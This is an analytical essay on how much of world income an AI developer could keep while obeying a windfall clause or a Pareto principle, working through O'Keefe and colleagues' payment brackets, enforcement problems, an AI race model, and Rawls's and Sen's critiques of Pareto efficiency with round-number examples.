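# Windfall clauses, Pareto principles and the limits on what AI developers may keep

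## The question and the terms it needs

Windfall clauses and Pareto principles are two kinds of rule for dividing the income that advanced artificial intelligence may bring. A windfall clause is a contract in which an AI company, before it has earned anything unusual, promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous. A Pareto principle is a mild moral test that a change passes if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Both sound as though they would restrain a company that came to own most of a much richer world. The question is how much of world income a company could keep while fully obeying either rule, if its AI multiplied that income by ten or by a hundred. The limit, if there is one, could be 5 percent or 99 percent, and it could stay fixed or rise as the gains grow.

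### Why anyone wants a rule

Wages spread income fairly widely because each person has only one brain to work with, while there is no such limit on how much capital a person can own. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) cite American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for ownership of public stock. The coefficient is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. They define transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people can, and they expect it to move income from wages to the owners of capital. They conclude that without redistribution, a narrow group, such as the owners of AI labs and data centers, would probably capture the gains.

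It is less certain which narrow group that would be. In their model, the scarce factor in a fully automated economy is hardware, meaning compute and robots, and its share of income rises toward 100 percent. A software company that rents its data centers could end up with little. A limit on what AI developers keep matters most if they also own the hardware or can charge as if they did.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people still build AI. Pay falls for workers whom AI can replace. It rises as fast as output for workers whom AI neither replaces nor employs, and faster for the people who build AI. Because total output grows, a government could tax the winners, fully compensate the losers and still have money left over. In either case, there is a large gain to divide, and the economics does not settle who should get it.

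In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a moral norm for this situation, the common good principle. It holds that people should develop superintelligence, by which he meant machine intelligence far beyond that of humans, only if everyone stands to benefit, and that its makers should serve moral ideals that a great many people accept. His first argument was fairness. Everyone bears the risk of the technology, including those who never consented, so everyone should get some of the benefit. His second was self-interest. Most people would take one galaxy's worth of resources for certain over a one-in-a-billion chance at a billion galaxies, so parties who do not yet know who will win the race have reason to agree to share. He conceded that the second argument is weaker for people who care about their rank, or whose values (a utilitarian's, for instance) give every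 extra galaxy the same worth as the last.

These are good reasons for everybody to get something, but they do much less to determine how much. A person who is sure of one galaxy already has what she stood to gain according to the argument from self-interest, however many galaxies the developer keeps. Bostrom called his formulation of the principle vague and wrote that it would eventually need sharpening into specific requirements that outsiders could verify. He illustrated it with a firm whose shareholders keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, with the excess going to humanity, and called this arrangement a windfall clause. He added that states could make a similar pact to share the excess evenly among everybody if any one state's output ever passed a very high fraction of world output, such as 90 percent.

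In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) developed the version for firms into a proposed contract. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford center where they did the work, published the full report in 2020. They defined a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The commitment had to be *ex ante*, meaning in force before any firm had a serious prospect of such profits. Donating meant, roughly, spending the money for the broad benefit of humanity, with special attention to harms from the AI that earned it. A "windfall function" would set the amount owed at each level of profit. They presented an enforceable clause as a credible commitment to prevent extreme income inequality from AI.

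In a 2019 talk about the project, Cullen O'Keefe said that the clause served the common good principle. He called its goal of distributing the gains from AI optimally "underdefined", because it raises deep questions of moral and political philosophy that the team did not try to answer. Leaving those questions open was sensible, since the team wanted companies to sign the clause, but it means that the numbers in the contract cannot be derived from the principle.

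### Better off, worse off, and compared with what

A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. An arrangement is Pareto-efficient when no such change is possible. These are the standard definitions, given in CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*. Miller's (1998) encyclopedia entry *Pareto principle* gives the example of a group that has divided up a basket of fruit. If some members can swap fruit and enjoy their portions more, while nobody enjoys theirs less, then under the principle they should swap, and keep swapping until no such trade is left.

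A small game from CORE Econ shows the difference between a Pareto improvement and Pareto efficiency. Two farmers, Anil and Bala, each choose between a toxic pesticide and a gentler method of pest control. If both choose the gentler method, each scores 3. If both spray, each scores 2. If only one sprays, he scores 4 and his neighbor scores 1. Going from both spraying to neither spraying is a Pareto improvement. But the outcome in which Anil sprays alone is also Pareto-efficient, because every move away from it leaves Anil worse off, and the Pareto criterion does not rank it below the outcome where both score 3. According to the same chapter, a distribution of food in which some people feast and others starve is Pareto-efficient too, provided that somebody enjoys every bite at least a little.

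A world with one owner and eight billion paupers can be Pareto-efficient if helping the paupers would make the owner worse off. Pareto efficiency therefore puts no limit on what a developer may keep. Requiring a Pareto improvement is a more serious option because it leaves no one worse off than they started, but it also allows a wide range of outcomes.

In the definition, "better off" refers to what people prefer, which need not be more money. A woman whose income doubles while a few shareholders come to own most of the planet might sincerely prefer the old world, and she would then count as worse off. Looking at incomes alone is the practical way to test a rule, but it leaves out such preferences and so makes the test easier for the developer to pass.

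"Worse off" needs a baseline against which to compare people's outcomes. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), an essay about how great abundance changes the incentives for conflict, Eric Drexler uses the current state of the world. Another possible baseline is the income each person would have had if transformative AI had never arrived. Over a long period, the two differ enormously. Bostrom calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous fifty years, the world would be about 34 times richer in 2100 than in 2014. Somebody living in 2100 on a 2014 income would be no worse off by the first baseline but far worse off by the second.

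The surplus is total income with AI minus the sum of everyone's baseline incomes. This is the amount people mean when they talk about sharing the gains, and it shrinks if anyone's baseline is set higher.

### What it takes to set a limit

This report tracks the developer's retained share, the fraction of total world income that the developer keeps after a rule takes effect. "Developer" means both the firm that builds the AI and the firm's owners. If world income is *Y* and the developer keeps *D*, the retained share is *D*/*Y*. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) covers the concentration of influence as well as income, and describes the limiting case as a single nation, organization or individual that owns and controls everything. Windfall clauses are narrower in scope. O'Keefe said that his project concerned the benefits of AI and did not address who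 controls it.

A rule is determinate if, given the facts, it fixes the largest share that the developer may keep. It is fully determinate if it fixes the exact division. "No developer may keep more than 20 percent of world income" is determinate but not fully determinate, because the developer might finish with 20 percent or with 3, and the remainder might go to governments, to the poorest billion people or to a handful of rival firms. The original windfall clause left part of the division open. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a schedule for how much a company would owe, but described the design of the payout as research still in its early stages. Bostrom had suggested dividing the excess evenly among all of humanity, which would settle who gets it, but he also allowed that some other universal moral criterion might serve.

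Rules fail to limit concentration in four ways. The simplest is that a rule allows too many different distributions. Jackson and Kanik found that the gains in their model could be divided in many ways that leave all workers better off. To calculate a tax, they had to add a target. They considered keeping replaceable workers at the consumption they had before AI, and letting all workers gain equally, so that replaceable workers keep their share of output. Both targets meet the requirement that nobody lose.

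Other rules would yield a figure if someone supplied a missing input. Bostrom and colleagues argue that a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan, who has never heard of AI, is exposed to the danger of its creation and should receive a "commensurate" portion of the benefits if things go well. The size of that portion presumably depends on the probability of disaster and on how much would compensate her for having to bear the risk. She would be owed far more if the risk were one in ten than if it were one in a thousand, and experts do not agree on the probability or the compensation. The baseline in a Pareto test is also a missing input.

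Discretion is a different defect, because more information would not remove it. Bostrom expected the common good principle to begin as a voluntary moral commitment, and a company that adopts it that way decides for itself how much sharing the common good requires. Bostrom and colleagues also ask for policies that prevent concentration from becoming "unnecessarily large", and whoever applies that standard must judge how much concentration is necessary. Two honest people with the same information could reach very different answers, and the person who decides may well own the company.

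The remaining failure is easy to overlook because the rule involved can be precise. If a rule guarantees everyone else a fixed total income *F*, the developer can keep at most 1 − *F*/*Y* of world income *Y*, and this limit rises toward 100 percent as *Y* grows. By Bostrom and colleagues' figures, paying every person $40,000 a year would take 5 percent of world output once the economy was about 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. If a developer owned all the rest, its share would be 95 percent. If the economy then grew tenfold, with the same population and the same payment, the payment would take 0.5 percent and the developer's share would be 99.5 percent.

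They would not count this as a defect, because they want a floor, not a ceiling. They write that it might hardly matter whether an extremely rich state gives away 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, so long as it does not give zero. Someone concerned about poverty can accept that, but it is alarming if the concern is concentration.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, the tax needed to compensate workers depends on whether the target is fixed or rises with the gains from AI. The tax that keeps replaceable workers at their old level of consumption first rises as AI improves, then falls because compensating them takes a shrinking share of the winners' income. The tax that gives all workers equal gains has to keep rising. If a single firm controls AI, its profits are at first too small to compensate the losers, but later a tax on those profits alone is enough.

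### The example

This report applies every rule to the same round numbers. Before AI, world income is 100 units a year, of which the developer receives 1 and everyone else 99. With AI, it is 1,000, or 10,000 in a larger case.

| | Before AI | With AI | Larger case |
|---|---|---|---|
| World income | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Developer | 1 | depends on the rule | depends on the rule |
| Everyone else | 99 | depends on the rule | depends on the rule |
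| Surplus over pre-AI incomes | 0 | 900 | 9,900 |
| One percent of world income | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The developer starts out richer than any real company. One unit is 1 percent of world income, or about $810 billion based on the 2017 figure of $81 trillion that Bostrom and colleagues use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, mentions profits of 1 percent of world GDP as a possible trigger for a windfall clause, and notes that the most profitable company still earns several hundred billion dollars less than that.

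Over the past century, world output per person has doubled about every 35 years. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take a little under 120 years and a hundredfold increase about 230. Transformative AI would speed this up. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that cheap human-level machine intelligence could raise world output by several orders of magnitude within a few years, and *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* considers a thousandfold expansion.

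The numbers are simplified in three ways that matter. The baseline is each person's income before AI, which is the lower of the two baselines described above and so the more generous to the developer. Everyone else is treated as one group, although the eight billion people sharing the 99 units include the very rich and the very poor, and a rule about the worst off needs that group broken down. The total stays at 1,000 or 10,000 whatever the rule, although a heavy levy might shrink it by discouraging investment. Having no rule can shrink the total too, because the monopolist in Jackson and Kanik charges more for AI, fewer firms use it, and output falls below the competitive level.

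## How a windfall clause computes what a developer owes

A windfall clause is an agreement between an AI firm and a distributor, an organization that receives the donated money and spends it for the public good. O'Keefe and colleagues allow that the developer could instead be a university or a nation, but they write mainly about private companies because those lead the field. Each year, the parties take the firm's profit from its accounts and divide it by gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, as estimated by a body such as the World Bank. The windfall function, the clause's schedule of payments, then converts the resulting percentage into the amount the firm owes.

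O'Keefe and colleagues use "windfall" for profits of about 1 percent of gross world product or more, a level they found no company had ever reached. When they wrote, only Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1 percent. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06 percent in 2018.

### The schedule

"The Windfall Clause" lists six properties that the payment schedule should have. Outsiders should be able to check easily what a firm owes (transparency). The amount should depend on the size of the world economy, since a profit that would be astonishing today could be modest in a much larger economy (scale-sensitivity); Bostrom's ceiling of a trillion dollars a year lacks this property. The money should be in proportion to the unemployment and inequality it has to relieve (adequacy). Firms should owe small sums before they reach a windfall, so that both sides can practice while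 little is at stake, and so that a firm that has already paid cannot easily argue in court that it never meant the promise seriously (pre-windfall commitment). Earning more should always leave a signatory better off (incentive alignment). Signing should not put a firm at a severe disadvantage against rivals that have not signed, or force it to cut its reinvestment too far (competitiveness).

Adequacy is a reason for high rates, while incentive alignment and competitiveness are reasons for lower ones. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrated one way to balance them, but warned that the best function might look very different. Their version works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits in its bracket. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of GWP, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of GWP, 20 percent on those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on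 everything above that.

They defended the rates largely by comparison with what companies already pay. A typical Fortune 500 company gives about 1 percent of its profits to charity, and 20 percent is slightly below the usual corporate tax rate. For the top rate, they reasoned that a firm with profits of 10 percent of GWP, even at an unusually high profit margin of 20 percent, would be taking in half of all the revenue in the world, so it would face few competitors. None of these comparisons measures how much money people would need if AI took their jobs. They judged that the rates would raise significant sums, which seems a weaker claim than that the rates would raise enough.

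In the worked example, a firm earns a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expects gross world product (GWP) to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, or 0.1 percent of GWP. It owes 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, about 9.8 percent of its profit. The firm keeps roughly $4.5 trillion, or 1.7 percent of GWP.

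The schedule is based on a firm's profit as a share of gross world product (GWP), so a firm with the same profit can owe much less in a larger economy. If the world economy were ten times bigger and the firm still earned $5 trillion, its profit would be under 0.2 percent of GWP and it would owe only $23.2 billion.

### What the developer keeps

The same brackets give the share a developer keeps at any level of profit. The table assumes a single firm that pays in full and leaves out taxes.

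| Profit (% of GWP) | Owed (% of GWP) | Kept (% of GWP) | Portion of profit owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 18% |
| 50 | 21.8 | 28.2 | 44% |
| 90.1 (running example) | 41.9 | 48.2 | 46% |
| 99.01 (larger case) | 46.3 | 52.7 | 47% |
| 100 | 46.8 | 53.2 | 47% |

In the running example, if everyone else still receives 99 units and the developer takes the other 901, the developer owes about 419 units and keeps 482, or 48 percent of world income. Everyone else ends up with about 518 units, a little over five times what they had before. In the larger case, the developer keeps 52.7 percent and everyone else has nearly 48 times their old income.

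The developer's retained share is nearly the same in the two cases, and it can never exceed 53.2 percent of world income, however large the economy becomes. A fixed payment to everybody, by contrast, shrinks toward zero as a share of world income as the economy grows. The windfall function therefore sets a definite limit on what one developer may keep, but that limit is more than half of world income.

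Incentive alignment explains part of this. If the top rate were 100 percent, a developer would keep 8.2 percent of GWP whether it earned 10 percent or 90. O'Keefe and colleagues rule that out because the firm might waste money to keep its profits down. They also rule out sudden jumps. If a firm that crossed 1 percent of GWP owed 20 percent of all its profits at once, it would keep 0.8 percent of GWP instead of 0.99, and would have to earn about 1.24 percent to be as well off as it was just below the line. So the amount kept has to keep rising with profit, and it peaks only when the firm's profits equal all of GWP.

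The developer could keep much less than half of world income and still gain from each extra dollar. With a top rate of 90 percent above 10 percent of GWP, it could keep at most 17.2 percent of world income. With a top rate of 99 percent, the limit would be 9.1 percent, and each extra dollar would still leave the firm slightly better off. The limit is 53.2 percent because "The Windfall Clause" sets the top rate at 50 percent, which it defends as leaving room for innovation even at very high profits. A higher rate would face the familiar objection that it deters investment, and it would give the firm a stronger reason to hide its earnings.

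### What counts as profit

A precise schedule gives a precise answer only if the parties agree on how to measure profit. O'Keefe and colleagues define profit as income before income tax, so the percentages in the table are not what shareholders would receive. A 25 percent tax on the 901 units, with no deduction for the donation, would leave the developer with about 26 percent of world income instead of 48.

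A tax could also raise the share a developer keeps. To avoid charging a firm twice, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax should replace the clause, with an independent body judging which taxes qualify. In their shorter conference paper, they mention releasing firms once the combined burden passes some reasonable threshold. If a 25 percent tax replaced the clause, the developer would keep 68 percent. Whoever decides what is reasonable would then have more effect on the developer's share than the brackets.

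Reinvestment opens a wider gap, because companies count research spending as a cost, which lowers their profit. Suppose the developer in the running example uses 600 of its 901 units to build its own next generation of AI. Its reported profit falls to 301, of which it owes about 119. It keeps the other 182 and a new asset that cost 600, so its owners control 78 percent of the year's world income even though the firm has obeyed the clause. The firm will owe money on the new AI's profits if it ever stops reinvesting. Until then, the clause limits what the owners can take out, but it does much less to limit what they accumulate.

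In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe said he increasingly favored a schedule based on a firm's market value. Firms can move money around to lower their profits, but they are reluctant to lower their own share price, which already reflects the profits investors expect from reinvestment. Under such a schedule, however, a firm might owe money in a year when it had earned nothing.

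The total owed also depends on how many firms share the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues deal well with subsidiaries, since the clause can cover the whole corporate group and add up its profits. Separate companies are harder to handle. If one firm earns 90 percent of GWP, it keeps 48.2 percent. If ten firms each earn 9 percent, each owes 1.6 percent of GWP and together they keep 73.9 percent. If a hundred firms each earn 0.9 percent, they owe almost nothing and together keep 89.2 percent. O'Keefe acknowledged in the interview that a windfall spread across many firms might trigger no serious payments at all. A hundred competing firms would be less alarming than one, but the same few investors could own shares in all of them. The 53.2 percent limit applies to a single company, and there is no similar limit on the industry or its owners.

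A developer can also share its gains through lower prices, so that they never appear as profit. Schnidman and Korinek, in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, argue that a lab can do more for social welfare by charging lower prices than by making large profits. It can also charge less in poor countries, which helps the people who need it most. In the running example, a developer that cut its prices until it earned 9 units would owe less than a tenth of a unit, and everyone else would have 991. The distributor therefore could not tell from a tiny payment under the clause whether the developer had been very generous or had hidden its profits.

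The clause also gives a firm no reason to choose low prices. The firm always keeps part of each extra dollar, which preserves its incentive to earn the profits that fund the donations. But this also means that the price that earns the most before the donation earns the most after it. A monopolist that signs will keep charging its customers the monopoly price, with the loss of output that Jackson and Kanik found in their model, and then give away some of the proceeds.

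Schnidman and Korinek also argue that a lab can raise growth and welfare by using its AI for research and investment before consumption. This is a fair argument for exempting reinvested earnings from the clause, but it also supports the behavior that makes a developer's holdings grow fastest.

### Collecting the money

O'Keefe and colleagues expect firms to look for ways to avoid paying once trillions of dollars are at stake. A firm might pay its profits to shareholders before the distributor collects, but American companies may pay dividends only from what remains after their debts, and a binding clause creates a debt. A firm might also sell its AI to a company that has not signed a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would be worse off after any sale for less than the AI is worth to the firm.

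The brackets strengthen that answer. A firm with a yearly profit of 2 percent of GWP owes about a tenth of that profit. If it sold its AI for twenty years' worth of profit, the price would be 40 percent of GWP, and the firm would owe 42 percent of the price.

An early sale is more dangerous. If the controlling shareholders privately expect one division to produce a windfall soon and the market does not, they could sell the division to an outside company at a modest price, take payment in that company's shares, and hand those shares to the firm's own investors. The windfall would then go to a company that had never promised to share it, and many of the firm's investors would own part of that company.

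The distributor could sue for breach, but English law might give it little. Courts set damages to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. When that depends on events that have not happened, the court estimates the chances and disregards speculative ones. The distributor would have to persuade a judge that a company with ordinary profits had been about to capture 1 percent of the world economy, and most of the evidence would be in the company's files. A judge can sometimes order a party to perform a contract instead of paying damages, but English courts generally refuse when the promise was a pure gift, when money would be an adequate remedy, or when the order would make the firm break a contract with a buyer who had acted in good faith.

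A firm might then decide that breaking its promise was cheaper. If it expected to owe $488 billion a year and thought the distributor had a 30 percent chance of recovering that much in court, breaking the promise would cut its expected bill to about $146 billion plus legal fees.

Careful drafting would help. The contract could leave the valuation to a panel of experts, although the firm would want skeptics on it. Both sides could declare in advance that they consider a windfall realistic, but a court might strike out the declaration as a penalty. The distributor could give something in return, so that the promise was no longer a gift, and the firm could promise a special class of shares, which courts are more willing to order a party to hand over. None of these measures would get an AI system back from an innocent buyer. But the problem mostly concerns breaches before the windfall, because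 afterward a court can look at actual profits instead of estimating them.

O'Keefe and colleagues are more optimistic about American law. Many states treat a pledge to charity as binding even if the charity has not yet acted on it. California and New York require some action in response, but setting up a distributor would probably be enough. They also think a Delaware court would refuse a shareholder's request to block the payments, because blocking them would take away an innocent recipient's contractual rights.

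All of this assumes that courts can still make the firm obey. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a firm with a windfall would be among the most powerful actors in the world and could bribe or threaten officials, or use its AI to find loopholes. They suggest making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* warns that by the time anyone needs a windfall clause, the people who control AI may be too powerful to tax. Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* concludes that societies should spread the opportunity to benefit from AI beforehand. O'Keefe called this worry about the rule of law very serious and rightly pointed out that it threatens every agreement made before advanced AI arrives, but that does not make the clause easier to enforce.

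### Why a firm would sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company could gain goodwill, recruit researchers who care about such things more easily, and lower the risk that governments will seize or heavily tax it by making a generous promise that it will probably never have to keep. They estimate that the promise would have an expected cost of about $649 million for a firm that, in 2019, had a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onward and discounted the future at 10 percent a year. They compare this with the $447 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year. The clause is cheaper than this comparison suggests, because the $649 million covers all future years and Gilead's donations cover only one.

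They also rely on the low cost to argue that directors may legally sign. Courts judge a business decision by its prospects at the time, as they do with stock options that later turn out to be worth billions. But the cost rises quickly as the windfall gets closer. With a 10 percent chance of the same payments starting in ten years, the promise would cost about $170 billion, some 260 times as much. The firms most likely to owe the money therefore have the most to lose by signing, and directors who waited would find signing harder to justify to shareholders.

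*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) argues more ambitiously that signing benefits the firms themselves. It adds a windfall clause to an existing model of a race to build transformative AI. Each firm has a certain capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a firm down, and the firm with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's care is also the probability of avoiding a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus a number called enmity, so if enmity is 0.5, losing to a safe winner is half as bad as a disaster.

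If the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's care equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a care level of 0.5 and faces a 50% chance of disaster. It would like to be more careful, but its rival would then overtake it.

A windfall clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, because the winner gives part of the prize away. How much this helps depends on how much the firms dislike the donations, which Bova and colleagues call donation enmity and measure on the same scale as enmity. If the winner pledges the entire prize, firms get the same payoff whoever wins, so nobody has a reason to cut corners. In their main example, with two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster without a clause is 23 percent and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. With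 a full pledge, the risk is zero and each firm's payoff is 1 minus donation enmity, so both firms gain if donation enmity is below about 0.42.

Firms become more interested in signing as the race gets more dangerous, for instance because more firms enter. They usually still want to sign after learning who is ahead. Bova and colleagues take this as evidence that early signatories would not want to withdraw. Once the firms know who is ahead, a smaller pledge can be enough. If the leader would otherwise take a care level of 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.4, pledging 62.5 percent of the prize makes the race fully safe and raises the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75.

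These results do not transfer easily to the brackets of O'Keefe and colleagues, under which a firm never gives up more than 47 percent of its profit. In the two-firm example, with a donation enmity of 0.3, a pledge of that size would cut the risk of disaster from 23 percent to about 15 percent. The full pledge that removes the risk would leave the developer nothing, and so would violate incentive alignment. The model omits this drawback because its firms start with fixed capabilities and never decide how much to invest. It also has only one winner. A leader so far ahead that it can take full care gains nothing from a clause, yet that is the firm most likely to end up with most of the world's income.

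Bova and colleagues handle holdouts by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so one refusal would be enough to stop it. In the interview, O'Keefe questioned the argument that the clause lets firms insure each other against losing the race, since investors can already insure themselves by buying shares in several firms. That is a good objection to the insurance argument, but it doesn't answer the claim that a clause makes the race safer, because owning shares in every company is no protection against a disaster that destroys them all.

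Companies have not taken up the idea. In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, AABoyles (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether a major AI company would commit to one by 2025. None did, and the 121 forecasters had put the chance at 1 percent. According to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, leading companies preparing to go public have instead outlined funds and pledges of shares, but have not yet settled who will decide where the money goes.

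## What the Pareto criterion allows developers to keep

A windfall clause binds only the firms that sign it, but the Pareto criterion is a moral test that anyone can apply to any firm's share. The useful version requires that AI leave nobody worse off than their baseline, which is enough to limit what developers may keep.

Let *Y* be total income with AI and *b* the sum of everyone else's baseline incomes. Everyone else must together receive at least *b*, so the developer may keep at most *Y* − *b*, which is a share of 1 − *b*/*Y*. In the running example, *b* is 99, so the developer may keep 901 of the 1,000 units, or 90.1 percent. In the larger case, it may keep 9,901 of 10,000, or 99.0 percent. If the economy grew another tenfold, the limit would be 99.9 percent.

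As with any fixed guarantee, the limit on what the developer may keep rises as the economy grows. The windfall schedule of O'Keefe and colleagues would collect about 419 of the 901 units, but the Pareto criterion lets the developer keep all of them.

*The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen 1999) gives a stricter version of the criterion, in which a change must help everybody. The developer could meet it by paying every person on Earth a dollar a year, which would cost only about $8 billion, or 0.001 percent of world income in the running example.

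The developer, who had 1 unit before AI, must not end up with less either, so any share from 0.1 percent to 90.1 percent satisfies the criterion.

The formula adds up incomes, but the test applies to each person separately. Suppose AI raises the pay of engineers and some other workers by a total of 50 units and cuts everyone else's by a total of 20. People outside the developer now have 129 units, well above 99, but the test fails until someone compensates those who lost the 20 units. If the developer pays, it keeps 851 units. If the workers who gained pay, it keeps 871. The developer can keep 901 only if nobody else gains anything.

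### No ranking below the limit

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, illustrates the problem with a fixed stock of goods divided between two people. Whatever one person gains the other loses, so every way of handing out the whole stock is efficient, including giving everything to one person. The criterion cannot rank these divisions, and Rawls concludes that choosing among them requires another principle, such as a principle of justice.

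The same is true of the 1,000 units. The developer could have 901 and everyone else 99, each side could have 500, or the developer could have 100. Moving between any two of these divisions leaves one side worse off. The criterion also does not rank an equal division of a smaller total above the most lopsided of the three. If a heavy levy cut world income to 800 and each side got 400, the developer would have 501 units less than under the 901 and 99 split, so the change would not be a Pareto improvement. Rawls would generally choose a just arrangement over an efficient but unjust one.

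Rawls's historical example is serfdom. If no reform could help the serfs without costing the landowners something, then serfdom is efficient. Under the same conditions a system of free labor may be efficient too, because changing it would hurt the free laborers. He thought it absurd to call both just. A developer that already has its windfall is in the landowners' position. If we apply the Pareto test a year late, with the developer's 901 units as the baseline, every tax on the developer fails.

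Rawls points out that, under the standard assumptions about competition, markets lead from each initial distribution of property and talent to a particular efficient outcome. But that outcome is only as fair as the initial distribution. With AI, the developer's share would depend on who owned the chips, data centers and models when the boom began, and the Pareto criterion gives no basis for judging whether those owners should have had them.

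According to Sen's history of the subject, economists came to rely on such a weak test because Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them in the 1930s that comparing one person's well-being with another's had no scientific basis. Without such comparisons, an economist cannot say that a thousand dollars is worth more to a pauper than to a billionaire. That left the Pareto comparison, which ignores distribution, and Sen thought a further criterion was clearly necessary. He describes the search for one as a kind of brinkmanship, in which theorists add requirements until only one procedure survives and stop just before they rule out everything.

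The criterion treats a 901–99 split and a 500–500 split as incomparable, not equally good. *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* gives the standard definitions: two options are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is.

The Pareto criterion treats 901–99 and 500–500 as incomparable, not as equally good. If they were equally good, adding one unit to the developer's side of the first split, making it 902–99, would make it better than 500–500. But the criterion does not rank 902–99 above 500–500, because everyone else is still much poorer. Some theorists have studied the Pareto extension rule, which treats all such pairs as ties. Under that rule, 902–99 ties with 500–500, and 500–500 ties with 901–99, yet 902–99 beats 901–99, so a tie does not mean that two splits are equally good.

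When the Pareto criterion doesn't rank two ways of dividing the gains from AI, another principle can still be used to choose between them. If the criterion ranked them as equally good, that would be a reason not to worry about how the gains are divided.

The Pareto criterion also gives no verdict when even one person disagrees. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, studied social rankings that may leave some pairs of options unranked. He proved that, under otherwise standard conditions, society follows the unanimous preferences of some group and leaves a pair unranked whenever two members of that group disagree about it. Under the Pareto rule, the group is the whole population, so one shareholder who prefers 901 units to 900 is enough to stop society from ranking a more equal split of the same total above the current one.

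### Choosing the baseline

The only way to move the limit within the criterion is to change *b*. The table applies several baselines to the same two economies.

| Baseline for everyone else | Units they must receive (running example) | Developer's limit | Developer's limit, larger case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before AI | 99 | 90.1% | 99.0% |
| Income in a later world without AI, doubled | 198 | 80.2% | 98.0% |
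| Income before AI, plus pay for a 10% risk of losing everything (risk-neutral) | 110 | 89.0% | 98.9% |
| The same risk, for more cautious people | 122 | 87.8% | 98.8% |
| Equal shares of income before AI | 100 | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Equal shares of an AI economy 40% as large | 400 | 60% | 60% |

The second row assumes that ordinary growth would have doubled everyone else's income by the time of the comparison, which takes about 35 years at the pace of the past century. For this baseline to lower the limit to 50 percent, everyone else would have to be on course for 500 units without AI, which takes about 82 years of ordinary growth. In the larger case, lowering the limit to 50 percent takes about 198 years.

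Nobody can observe the world without AI, so the developer would argue that its economy would have grown slowly, and everyone else that it would have grown quickly. The comparison is also difficult over long periods, because building transformative AI would change who meets whom and which children are born, a "butterfly effect" that *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) mentions. Most people living in 2100 with AI would never have existed without it, so they have no alternative income to compare with their own. Rawls's approach avoids this problem because he compares the prospects of representative people in each social position, not particular individuals. But it also makes the test cruder, since a group's average can rise while some of its members are ruined.

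Risk raises the baseline in another way. Suppose that building AI carries a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. People would be paid only if things went well, so someone who cares only about the average outcome needs an income that, multiplied by 0.9, is at least as much as before. For everyone else together, that is 110 units. Most people are more cautious. If well-being rises with the square root of income, they need 122 units at a 10 percent risk and 396 at a 50 percent risk, which lowers the developer's limit to 60.4 percent.

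These figures assume that money can compensate people for the risk of death, but for some people it can't. To accept a 10 percent risk of death, a person must expect the good outcome to be at least a ninth better than her present life. If no amount of money would improve her life that much, the criterion forbids anyone to build the AI. Among eight billion people there is surely somebody like this. Other people would take the risk without payment. Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligence to bring technology that could free people from biological aging, and a man of eighty might accept a large risk for that.

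The Risk Compensation Principle is milder than the Pareto criterion. Under it, policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, especially when the harm would kill them and so make later compensation impossible. The principle comes with a warning that a rule which charges innovators for the harm they might do, without crediting them for the good, could have worse results than a rule that did neither. The principle is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody loses.

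Rawls suggests starting instead from a world where everyone has equal rights and equal income, and accepting inequalities only if they make everyone better off than that. If the benchmark is the old world economy divided equally, the limit on what developers may keep hardly changes, and some people may even end up worse off. An equal share of world income in 2017 was about $11,000, so a nurse earning $60,000 could lose most of her salary without violating the criterion.

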